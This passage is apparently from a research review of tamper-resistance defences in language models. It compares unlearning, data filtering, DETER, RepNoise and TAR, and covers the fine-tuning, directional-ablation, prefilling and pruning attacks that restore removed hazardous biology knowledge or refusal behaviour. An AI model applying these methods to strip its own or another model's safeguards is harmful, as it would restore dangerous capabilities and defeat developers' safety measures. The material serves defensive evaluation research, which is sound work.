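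The success of random noise suggests that the large distance may be a by-product rather than the cause. The noise moves a network with 11 million weights by about 66 units (0.02 × √11,000,000) without targeting the forgotten pictures. It presumably damages everything the model has learned, and training on the retain set then repairs only what that set covers.

This could explain why, according to Rosati and colleagues, attempts to increase the distance have not worked as a defence for language models. Siddiqui and colleagues could repair their classifiers cheaply, using nearly all the original training data. A language model's developer would have to repair the damage with a tiny fraction of the original training text, or pay for something close to full training.

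Studies of language models have looked at straight paths between models more than at the distances between them. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) tested mixtures of an original model and an unlearned one along the line between them and found that forgetting builds up unevenly. The mixed model can behave much like the original for most of the way and then forget sharply. Verbatim recall of the forgotten text usually falls before knowledge of its content, which they describe as suppressing first and unlearning later.

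Uneven forgetting could make a defence easy to undo. If forgetting began only at t = 0.8, an attack that moved the weights a fifth of the way back along the line would restore all the original behaviour, even though the weights would still be much closer to the defended model than to the original. But real attacks don't have to follow that line, and Cheng and Amiri did not track where the weights went during relearning.

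They also interpolated between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. On measures of forgetting, only NPO produced models that were smoothly connected to the retrained ones. This fits the results from image classifiers, in which easily reversed models were connected to the original. Both results suggest that many methods achieve the desired score without producing a model like one that never learned the material.

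Smooth paths are limited evidence, though. On one curved path between two RMU models trained on the same news articles, accuracy on the forget and retain sets hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage, which is best near zero, swung between −100 and +100. Models can be close in weights and accuracy and still differ in how much they reveal about the forgotten data.

### Reverting towards pretraining

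An attack might also return the model to its state before any fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a kind of elasticity, which pulls them back towards the text they learned from in pretraining, the long first stage of training. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring more, so

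k₁·Δl₁ = k₂·Δl₂,

where k is a spring's stiffness and Δl is how far it stretches. In the analogy, the stiffness is the size of a dataset and the stretch is how much worse the model fits it after a disturbance. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little further training should worsen the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much.

The proof covers a model trained on all the datasets together, including the new one, in proportion to their size. A fine-tuning attack uses only the new data, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

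To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster at first and levelled off at lower values. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, which may explain the faster fall but not the lower final scores. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and argues that reversion is strongest when the new examples differ most from what the safety-trained model would predict.

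These experiments measure only behaviour. Safety scores fall and then level off, and the researchers interpret the plateau as the point where the model has come close to its pretrained state. They did not compare the model's activations or weights with those of the pretrained model. Training on unsafe examples also teaches the model to give unsafe answers, so its scores could drop to the same level without any tendency to return to its pretrained state.

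Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment offers some independent evidence that further training returns a defended model to an earlier state. Models treated with gradient difference or trained on incorrect answers recovered facts from pretraining but mostly not the invented birthdays they had learned later, as we would expect if they were returning to their pretrained state. RMU models recovered both, so they seem to return to the fine-tuned model they were made from.

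### New routes to the same behaviour

If fine-tuning removes refusal by changing the weights that refusal depends on, freezing those weights should protect it. Wei and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-chat, freezing the weights with the highest importance scores for refusal and fine-tuning the rest on ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning on such data is often enough to weaken refusal.

| Share of weights frozen | Compliance after the smallest attack | After a larger attack | After the largest attack |
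|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing gave substantial protection only against the smallest attack. Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, the largest attack raised compliance with harmful requests to 89%. An attack can therefore remove refusal without changing the highest-scoring weights.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism, but they did not look for them inside the network. The unfrozen weights might build a new route, cancel the output of the frozen ones, or stop the frozen ones from receiving the signal that triggers refusal. In the last two cases, the activations in later layers could closely resemble those of a model without refusal training. Orgad and colleagues also found a second, almost entirely separate set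 of refusal weights, which makes it less surprising that freezing one set fails.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) offers more direct evidence that a model can regain an ability without rebuilding the parts it originally used. The researchers took models trained to find names in text and deleted the neurons that represented particular concepts. After retraining, the models performed as well as before, and the concepts reappeared in other neurons. Those neurons had often represented something similar already and now responded to a mixture of old and new concepts. However, deleting neurons forces the model to use others, while a defence that only suppresses knowledge leaves the original mechanism in place, and further training may simply reactivate it.

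### Neurons that suppress knowledge

A defence can add neurons that work against an answer without weakening the neurons that support it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, call them spurious unlearning neurons. They score a neuron's influence on an answer much as Wei and colleagues score a weight's importance, but they keep the sign:

A = h · ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A neuron with a negative influence pushes the answer down.

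Suppose supporting neurons contribute +5 to an answer and opposing neurons −1. Erasing the knowledge would reduce the +5 towards zero. Adding suppressors would leave the +5 unchanged and move the −1 to −5. The total is near zero either way, but in the second case an attacker only has to disable the suppressors.

Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of change in a 3-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned facts about celebrities. With most unlearning methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. The suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the queries and keys of the attention layers, where they can cut the links between tokens.

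They also used the logit lens to compare the right answer with a random wrong one. In layers 18 to 27 of a model unlearned with gradient difference, the lens ranked the right answer higher only about 20% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the lens's choice would give the right answer about 80% of the time, so these layers still contain information about which answer is right.

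Influence scores are only estimates, because they extrapolate the effect of a large change in a neuron from the effect of a small one. Łucki and colleagues' pruning experiment is better evidence that RMU models contain suppressors, since deleting 0.9% of the weights restored much of the lost biology score.

What happens to these neurons during relearning is less clear. Yang and colleagues retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. They used only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, so every model started at 0%, and guessing among the three options would score about 33%. RMU rose to 52.6% and gradient difference to 48.1%, both well above guessing. NPO reached 18.3%, which is below guessing and so isn't evidence of recovery. The tests may have been small, since several of the reported percentages are consistent with only 19 questions.

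Unlearning with gradient difference had strengthened both the positive and the negative influences in the model, and the conflict between them became more pronounced after the relearning attack. If relearning had simply disabled the suppressors, the strong negative influences should have faded instead. The behaviour partly returned, but the influences apparently moved further from the original pattern. This is some of the best evidence that relearning can leave a language model in a new internal state, although it comes from one model and the paper doesn't directly compare the attacked model's influences with the original's.

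Yang and colleagues also propose SSIUU, a method that penalizes changes in negative influences during unlearning. In the model trained with SSIUU, influences stayed almost the same during the attack (a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73 for gradient ascent), and the model's score rose only to 14.8%.

### Which returns researchers have measured

The table compares defences by the strongest kind of return for which there is evidence. "Unknown" means there seems to be no published measurement.

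| Defence | Behaviour | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Returns easily | Unknown | Unknown, but refusal can disappear without changes to its highest-scoring weights |
| RMU | Returns almost fully | Dominant components mostly return in Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown |
| Gradient ascent and NPO | Return almost fully on WMDP | Dominant components mostly return in Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown |
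| Gradient difference | Returns for facts from pretraining | Neurons' influences don't settle back in a small Llama model | Unknown |
| CIR with MCU | Returns partly | Unknown after relearning | Unknown |
| RepNoise | Returns under some attacks | Harmfulness probes don't recover, possibly because the attack failed | Unknown |
| TAR | Returns under some attacks | Unknown | Unknown |

Further training is unlikely to return an RMU model's weights exactly to their original values. RMU changes only three matrices in Zephyr, while ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them, and nothing in arithmetic problems would push those three back to their old values. Yet training on arithmetic restored most of the biology score that a Llama model had lost to RMU. The attack probably only has to weaken the added vector until the later layers can use the signal again, and many different weight changes could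 do that.

Further training can restore a TAR model's biology score, but researchers don't know how. Qi and colleagues saw smooth recovery in some attacks, which could reflect either a return to the original activations or a new route through the damaged network. Nobody seems to have compared a TAR model's activations before and after a successful attack.

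## Does removing the information make relearning slow?

Removing the information does not necessarily make relearning slow. If a model contains no trace of a fact, an attacker has to supply it, but the model may then learn it in very few steps. Language models that never saw hazardous material have resisted fine-tuning for much longer than models defended after training, which is the best evidence that lacking the information slows learning. But researchers have built models that hold no information about a task and learn it in one step. They have also shown that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing anything it computes.

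### The argument for absence

The researcher Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that a model trained without hazardous material "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues tried to turn this intuition into a theorem. They estimate the probability that fine-tuning takes the released weights θ₀ to weights θ* that do well on harmful text, and they write it as a product of two factors. One is

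exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)),

where L is the error on harmful text. The other, called reachability, adds up the possible training paths from θ₀ to θ* and depends on the gradients along them. According to the theorem, the probability is lowest when the mutual information I(X;Z) between the harmful inputs X and the activations Z is as low as possible. RepNoise's noise term aims for exactly that.

The theorem gives the defence only weak support. Its formula is a simplified approximation of an earlier result, and the first factor, as printed, grows when a defence raises the starting error, although the argument needs it to shrink. The theorem also doesn't give a number of training steps. RepNoise's failures against attacks with more data don't refute the theorem, because a low noise term doesn't show that RepNoise removed the information. Models that never had the information are a better test of the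 theorem.

### Models that never saw the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text about hazardous biology. They listed key terms from the WMDP biology forget set and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to put flagged but harmless documents back into the final-stage text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

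The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the WMDP biology questions, and the strongly filtered model scored 39.9%. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but many of the answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered model 34.7%. When the models rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored at chance.

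O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. On the forum LessWrong, Kyle O'Brien (2026) discusses the work's limits and reports that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, applied to a model trained on unfiltered data, failed more than ten times sooner than filtering.

The clearest sign that the filtered models lacked the knowledge comes from training on unrelated text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. If the filtered models had still contained the knowledge but suppressed it, this training should have restored at least some of it, as training on arithmetic problems did for RMU.

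Filtering does not stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together.

The resistance is also modest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full attack of this kind costs less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle, because the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

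Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even in the largest model. Larger models learned faster per step but cost more to restore because they had more performance to recover. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

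One of their results complicates the test with unrelated text. They fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-weight model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins also improved, with their rank correlation with the true measurements rising from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The filtered model can hardly have been recovering hidden knowledge of viral proteins, because the filter had removed those proteins and their close relatives. It must have learned something about mutations in general. A higher score after unrelated training is therefore good evidence of recovery only if the training material couldn't help the model work out the answers.

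### Training against the material

A developer can also use the removed documents to train the model to do poorly on a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the documents most related to medicine, about a fifth of the total, from the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on the most medical of these documents.

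They compared DETER with filtering alone, with a filter that removes single tokens instead of whole documents, and with RMU applied to an already filtered model. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as a model trained on all the data. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this point soonest. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed.

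| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER required more than twice as many tokens as filtering or RMU at every model size, and about 20 times as many as filtering at the largest.

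The amount of information in the weights can't explain this advantage. Filtering makes the weights independent of the removed documents, except for what the remaining text reveals about them. Training against those documents makes the weights depend on them again. By Deeb and Roger's strict standard, a DETER model may therefore contain more information about the removed documents than a filtered one, yet it takes longer to relearn the subject.

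A model's performance at release also doesn't predict how long relearning will take. In the largest models, RMU raised the error on medical questions more than DETER did, but the RMU model needed only about a fourteenth as many tokens to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi found another example involving the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes and keeps running averages of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model was far worse at medicine on release, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

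The token counts are probably too small to measure medical knowledge. A text of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a short novel and could teach a model very little medicine, so a filtered model that catches up after reading that much has probably learned mostly the style and vocabulary of medical papers. Scores on medical questions are more relevant, and those results are mixed. At the two largest sizes, DETER models still scored lower than document-filtered models at the end of a longer attack, but they had caught up with token-filtered ones.

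Every method in the comparison eventually failed. DETER's best result, 2.09 million tokens, is 0.01% of that model's training tokens. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of the growth with model size is due to chance.

### No information, one step

Domenic Rosati, the first author of the RepNoise paper, also led the October 2026 paper that challenges the link between information and relearning. In it, Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is X itself, and the model's output is

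Z = aX.

The developer releases the model at a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer or the input. The error on any example is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, after which every answer is correct.

Relearning is slower from a = −1 than from a = 0. By the RepNoise theorem, a = 0 should be the hardest starting point, because I(X;Z) is zero only there. At a = −1 the model always gives the wrong answer, so flipping the sign gives the right one, and the output carries a full bit of information. But this model is further from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, it takes 29 steps to bring a within 0.1 of its target, compared with 22 from a = 0. Training against an answer can leave more information in a model and still make relearning slower, which may be part of what happens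 in DETER.

The one-weight model learns quickly because its input already contains the answer in a usable form. Learning virology is a much harder task, and a language model is unlikely to do it in one step. But the example is enough to refute the general rule that removing information makes relearning slow. If the minimum number of steps depends only on the amount of information, it can't be more than one when the information is zero.

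Adding a second weight shows that two models can be equally empty and still learn at completely different speeds. The output is now

Z = abX,

and the error is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. At (a, b) = (0, 1), these are −1 and 0, so one step with a step size of 1 leads to (1, 1) and perfect answers. At (0, 0), both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. The outputs are identical in both cases, and so is the information, but one model learns at once and the other not at all.

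However, the second model's resistance is fragile. If someone moves both weights to 0.01, the same gradient descent brings ab to about 0.96 in seven steps. A defence that leaves a model at such a point stops only attackers who start gradient descent from the exact weights the developer left.

Rosati and colleagues found similar differences in small language models. In one experiment, they froze a model with 160 million weights and added a final part that sorted news articles by topic. They set one matrix in this part to zero, so its output carried no information, and varied the scale of the matrix before it. At full scale, retraining the zeroed matrix usually restored good accuracy in a single step. At a fiftieth of that scale, it took about 300 steps, and at slightly smaller scales, 500 steps weren't enough. An attacker could cancel the difference with a larger step size, so the small scale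 offers no lasting protection.

In another experiment, they trained a very small model, BERT-Tiny, to sort news into four topics and then scrubbed its ability to tell two of them apart. Relearning took 252 steps on average, compared with 75 for a copy that had never been trained to sort news. The comparison isn't perfect, because the untrained copy couldn't sort the other two topics either. A model with random weights failed to learn the task within 1,000 steps.

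The random model learned far more slowly than the scrubbed model, even though a linear probe could extract slightly more information about the topics from the random model's last layer (0.140 nats against 0.115, where a nat is about 1.44 bits). The random model lacked general knowledge of language, which the probe didn't measure.

### The same function at a different speed

Enlarging an attention layer's queries and shrinking its keys to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it changes how fast the model learns. To see why, suppose a query and a key are single numbers, q and k, and training needs to raise their product. The gradient for q is proportional to k, and the gradient for k is proportional to q.

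If q and k both start at 1 and the step size is 0.01, one step raises each to 1.01 and their product to about 1.020. If q starts at 2 and k at 0.5 instead, the product is still 1, but a step with the same step size raises q by 0.005 and k by 0.02, which brings the product to about 1.043. The rescaled pair computes the same thing at the start but learns about twice as fast.

In general, multiplying the queries by α and dividing the keys by α has the same effect as training the original model with the queries' step size divided by α² and the keys' step size multiplied by α². Rescaling therefore retunes the attack, and relearning that looks slow under one attack may be fast under a better-tuned one. We can't tell from the pair of numbers which scale is fastest in a real network, where thousands of queries and keys interact and too large a step can do harm.

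In the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model, rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25. Rosati and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates for each version, so a single badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the difference. They ran this comparison only once.

### Rescaling the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the idea to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each on 1,173 WMDP biology questions in one pass of 293 steps and kept 100 questions for testing. They also trained a version of the filtered model rescaled to learn faster and a version of the unfiltered model rescaled to learn more slowly. The table gives averages over three runs.

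| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's disadvantage. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed information from the unfiltered model. In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper-resistance results O'Brien and colleagues reported are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the scale at which the developers happened to release the weights.

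The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. On the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. With 100 questions, each accuracy also has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The three runs don't reduce that uncertainty much, because they used the same test questions and differed only in the order of the training questions.

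The comparison also omits the most important model, an unfiltered one rescaled to learn faster. Rosati and colleagues themselves prove that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker can reach, so a fair test of filtering would compare the fastest-learning filtered and unfiltered models. If rescaling speeds up both, filtering may keep its whole advantage.

Training on the rescaled weights may have damaged the slowed unfiltered model rather than just teaching it more slowly. After training, it got 42.7% of the held-out questions right, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.8% for the same model before any training, though on the full set of questions. The drop may not be real, because ten points is about the margin of error and the two teams may have scored answers differently.

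The attack was also very different from the one the filtered models had resisted. O'Brien and colleagues trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text and tested on questions that models couldn't easily guess. Rosati and colleagues trained on about a thousand multiple-choice questions from the full benchmark, where a model can gain a lot by learning that the longest option is often right. The filtered model's final score of 45.3% is about what it would get by always picking the longest option.

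They also used plain gradient descent, under which rescaling has an especially large effect. Adam, a more common optimizer, adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so all weights move by roughly similar amounts. Doubling the queries and halving the keys would then change the relative speed of each by a factor of about two instead of four. Rescaling would probably still matter, but nobody seems to have measured how much on these models.

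Rosati and colleagues are more careful in the paper's discussion section than in its introduction. They say in the discussion that their result limits what information removal alone can certify, and that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks in other ways. The evidence fits this weaker claim. It shows that a single relearning curve can't separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of scale, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

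The filtering team doesn't seem to have published a reply to the rescaling experiment. The closest is O'Brien's LessWrong post from autumn 2026, which doesn't mention rescaling. O'Brien writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open models, because attackers can fine-tune on the missing material or put it in the prompt, and he worries that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too rosy picture". He concedes some of what Rosati and colleagues concede, but for a different reason.

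### What a guarantee would have to bound

To guarantee slow relearning, a developer would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at each step. For small steps of gradient descent, the error falls by about

η · gᵀKg,

where η is the step size and g describes how the error depends on the model's outputs. The matrix K, called the tangent kernel, describes how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In the model with output abX, K is a² + b². It equals 1 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so it separates the two cases that information can't tell apart. For the query and key, K is q² + k², which rises from 2 to 4.25 when someone doubles one and halves the other.

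Suppose the error on hazardous text starts at 3 and an attacker needs to reduce it to 1. If no step can reduce it by more than 0.001, the attack needs at least 2,000 steps. The limit has to hold at every point on every path the attacker might take, because K changes with the weights. Measuring K only at release would have made the model at (0, 0) look perfectly safe. The limit also has to cover rescaled versions of the model, larger step sizes and other optimizers.

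Rosati and colleagues prove that if K stays large enough in the directions that matter, the attack will succeed within a certain number of steps. This bound can show that a defence is weak, but proving that a defence is strong would require an upper limit on the attack's progress.

Counting steps also leaves out how hard the data is to obtain. Removing information does guarantee that the attacker has to supply any missing fact that nobody could guess. Even the one-weight model needs an example with the right answer for its single training step. This requirement protects little when the material is public, as the viral protein sequences were. It could protect much more when experts have to assemble the material, as they did for WMDP.

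## Can internal analysis predict which attacks will succeed?

Internal analysis has correctly predicted some weaknesses, mainly where researchers found the mechanism behind a defence and then attacked it. It has been much less reliable at showing that a defence is safe. Nobody seems to have examined a defended model, ranked several kinds of attack by how well they should work on it, and then tested the ranking.

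### What counts as a prediction

An internal prediction must be based on the model's internals or its training objective, not on the results of earlier attacks. Researchers must make it before they see the attack's result, and it must be possible for that result to contradict it.

That last condition is hard to meet, because nearly every defence fails. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, five of which had published defences. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing it is. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised harmfulness above 0.74, so anyone could have correctly predicted, without internal analysis, that some attack would defeat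 each of the five defences.

Predicting the most effective attack isn't much harder. One class of fine-tuning attack produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so someone who always guessed that class would have been right two-thirds of the time. An internal analysis is useful only if it is right more often than that.

### Forecasting from the training objective

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest forecast so far. It reduces the training objectives of fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning to four templates.

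| Template | What the training does | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Keeps refusals stable when small changes disturb the weights or activations | The model within disturbances of that size | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Strips useful structure from activations on harmful text | The representations present at release | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | Imposes a condition on the model after a simulated attack | The model over an attack of that length | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
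| Coupling | Links progress on harmful text to a loss of general ability | The link as training left it | SEAM, SDD |

In the first template, for example, training minimizes

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ·L_c(θ),

where θ is the weights, L_align is the error on refusals and ordinary answers together, L_c is the error on ordinary tasks alone, and Δ is a set of small disturbances. Training makes the worst case within Δ acceptable but places no condition on the model outside Δ, and after release the attacker decides how far to move the weights. The third template has the same gap. It minimizes

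L_align(θ) + λ·R(θ′),

where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack and R penalizes whatever the developer wants to avoid at that point. Nothing in the objective constrains the model after a longer attack.

From this, Zloczower and colleagues predicted that a defence that resists an attack early on will resist it less as the attacker keeps training. To test this, they applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ran one harmful fine-tuning attack at three strengths. All 72 runs on defended models left the model more harmful than at release. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest strength, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the attack, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

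The prediction could have failed, but it was easy to meet. Training on harmful answers makes almost any model more harmful, and a rise of 0.022 counted as a success. The comparison with the undefended model is more informative, but its evidence for the explanation is mixed. If a defence protects a limited region, harmfulness should stay low until the model leaves that region. In most runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Some of these defences may have given little protection to begin with. The researchers also didn't measure whether a model had left its protected region when the defence failed.

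VAA was the main exception. It trains a model to keep refusing after small weight changes, focusing on the examples the model handles worst. The VAA-trained Zephyr's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every strength. But that model was already much less capable at release, scoring 0.425 on a set of general questions, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr.

In other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness ended at 0.241 and the general score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to chance. CTRAP trains a model to collapse under harmful fine-tuning, but Zephyr collapsed only partly at the highest strength. Its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

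The six defences did not include RepNoise, TAR or any defence from the information-removal template. Booster and CTRAP represented the simulated-attack template, but each simulates a single harmful step, whereas TAR simulates dozens. The templates predict that protection will end but not when, and the length of the simulation doesn't predict this either. In its developers' own tests, TAR held up for several times as many steps as they had simulated.

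Each of the 72 runs also used a single random seed, and all used the same attack data.

### Attacking a known mechanism

Łucki and colleagues made a more specific prediction from an internal finding. Earlier work had shown that one direction in the activations controls refusal, so they asked whether unlearning creates similar directions and whether removing them would restore the knowledge. The prediction held almost exactly for RMU, because RMU works by adding a large vector to the activations. For the two other defences they tried, NPO and refusal training with DPO, removing directions recovered less than two thirds of the lost biology score.

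In the same experiments, one internal measurement gave a misleading prediction. Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to see whether the correct option was visible before the output. They then attacked all three defended models. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions, and the defended versions scored between 27.9% and 29.9%.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
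| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After light fine-tuning | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After removing directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| After deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

RMU was the easiest of the three to undo under all four attacks, although a developer who trusted the lens would have picked it as the safest. A low lens reading can therefore come from a disruption that is easy to remove, but three models are too few to show that lens readings are generally misleading. Łucki and colleagues didn't present the lens result as a prediction of resistance, but they did conclude from it that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than DPO does.

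Researchers who find a mechanism that suppresses knowledge can disable it and see whether the knowledge returns, but they have no comparable test when they fail to find the knowledge in the model.

### Defending against one attack and facing another

If a defence protects only against the kind of attack it was trained to resist, a different kind should succeed. Kuo and colleagues tested this on two defences against fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. They reasoned that these models still contained harmful knowledge from pretraining, so attacks that need no training might bring it out. They used directional ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a compliant answer.

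On three sets of harmful requests, directional ablation raised the success rate on an 8-billion-weight SEAM model from 0–2% to 73–96%. Ablation brought the original model to 85–97%, so SEAM gave little protection. TAR gave more, with the success rate rising from 4–29% to 26–62%, but it had also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Prefilling alone added at most 9 percentage points. The ablation figures are upper estimates, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many variants of the attack worked.

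They also tested the reverse case with a defence they call ART, which simulates directional ablation during training. In a separate comparison on one set of requests, ART cut ablation success from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning success at 76.8%, compared with 76.6% for the original model. RepNoise barely affected fine-tuning success in this test either, at 75.8%. TAR reduced fine-tuning success to 50.4% and ablation success to 83%, so its protection against fine-tuning carried over slightly to ablation. Applying ART on top of TAR lowered fine-tuning success to 43% and ablation success to 67%.

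Proud and Fram found the same lack of transfer in Qwen3-8B. They trained three models to refuse questions about invented facts on film directors, and three more to keep refusing while the training program removed the refusal direction layer by layer. When they later attacked the models by removing directions, the plain models stopped refusing entirely, while the hardened ones still refused 88.8% to 99.9% of the time. But fine-tuning overcame the refusal training in all six models at the smallest budget the researchers measured. The hardened models might still have lasted longer than the plain ones on a smaller budget.

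In both studies, the training objective was a good guide to which attack a defence would resist, without any need to examine the model's activations. Kuo and colleagues did examine activations afterwards, to explain why TAR had held up better than SEAM. In a plot, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart in the TAR model, closer in SEAM and closest in the original, which matches the order of resistance. The plot couldn't have served as a forecast, because the activations came from models that the researchers had already attacked. An unrelated measure would put three models in the right order one time in six. In another of their plots, some harmful requests moved in among the harmless ones and the model still refused them, which counts against separation as the explanation.

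### Does one attack's success predict another's?

An easier alternative to internal analysis is to run a few attacks and extrapolate to the rest. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods, including RMU, RepNoise and TAR, to make Llama 3 8B unlearn biology knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added one published TAR model. They then attacked all 65 models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

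Prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less strongly and less consistently, both with each other and with prompt attacks. Three principal components accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the eleven attacks recovered. The researchers take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, it could help in predicting attacks from internals. But five of the eleven were prompt attacks that behaved much alike, which makes the small number of components less surprising. The first component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology text from the other attacks.

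The analysis also provides little evidence about TAR. It weighted each model by how well the model had unlearned biology while remaining useful, on a scale where 1 is ideal. The best TAR model the team trained scored 0.09 and the best circuit-breaking model scored 0.96, so TAR carried about a tenth as much weight. Yet TAR was the only method that mostly withstood fine-tuning. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biology score by more than 10 points, while the other methods failed within a few dozen steps.

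Fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60. Prompt attacks don't give a similar estimate for fine-tuning, because a model that resists prompts may still give way to fine-tuning. Internal measurements should predict better than these results, which come from the models' behaviour and were available only after the team had run the attacks.

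### A score computed before any attack
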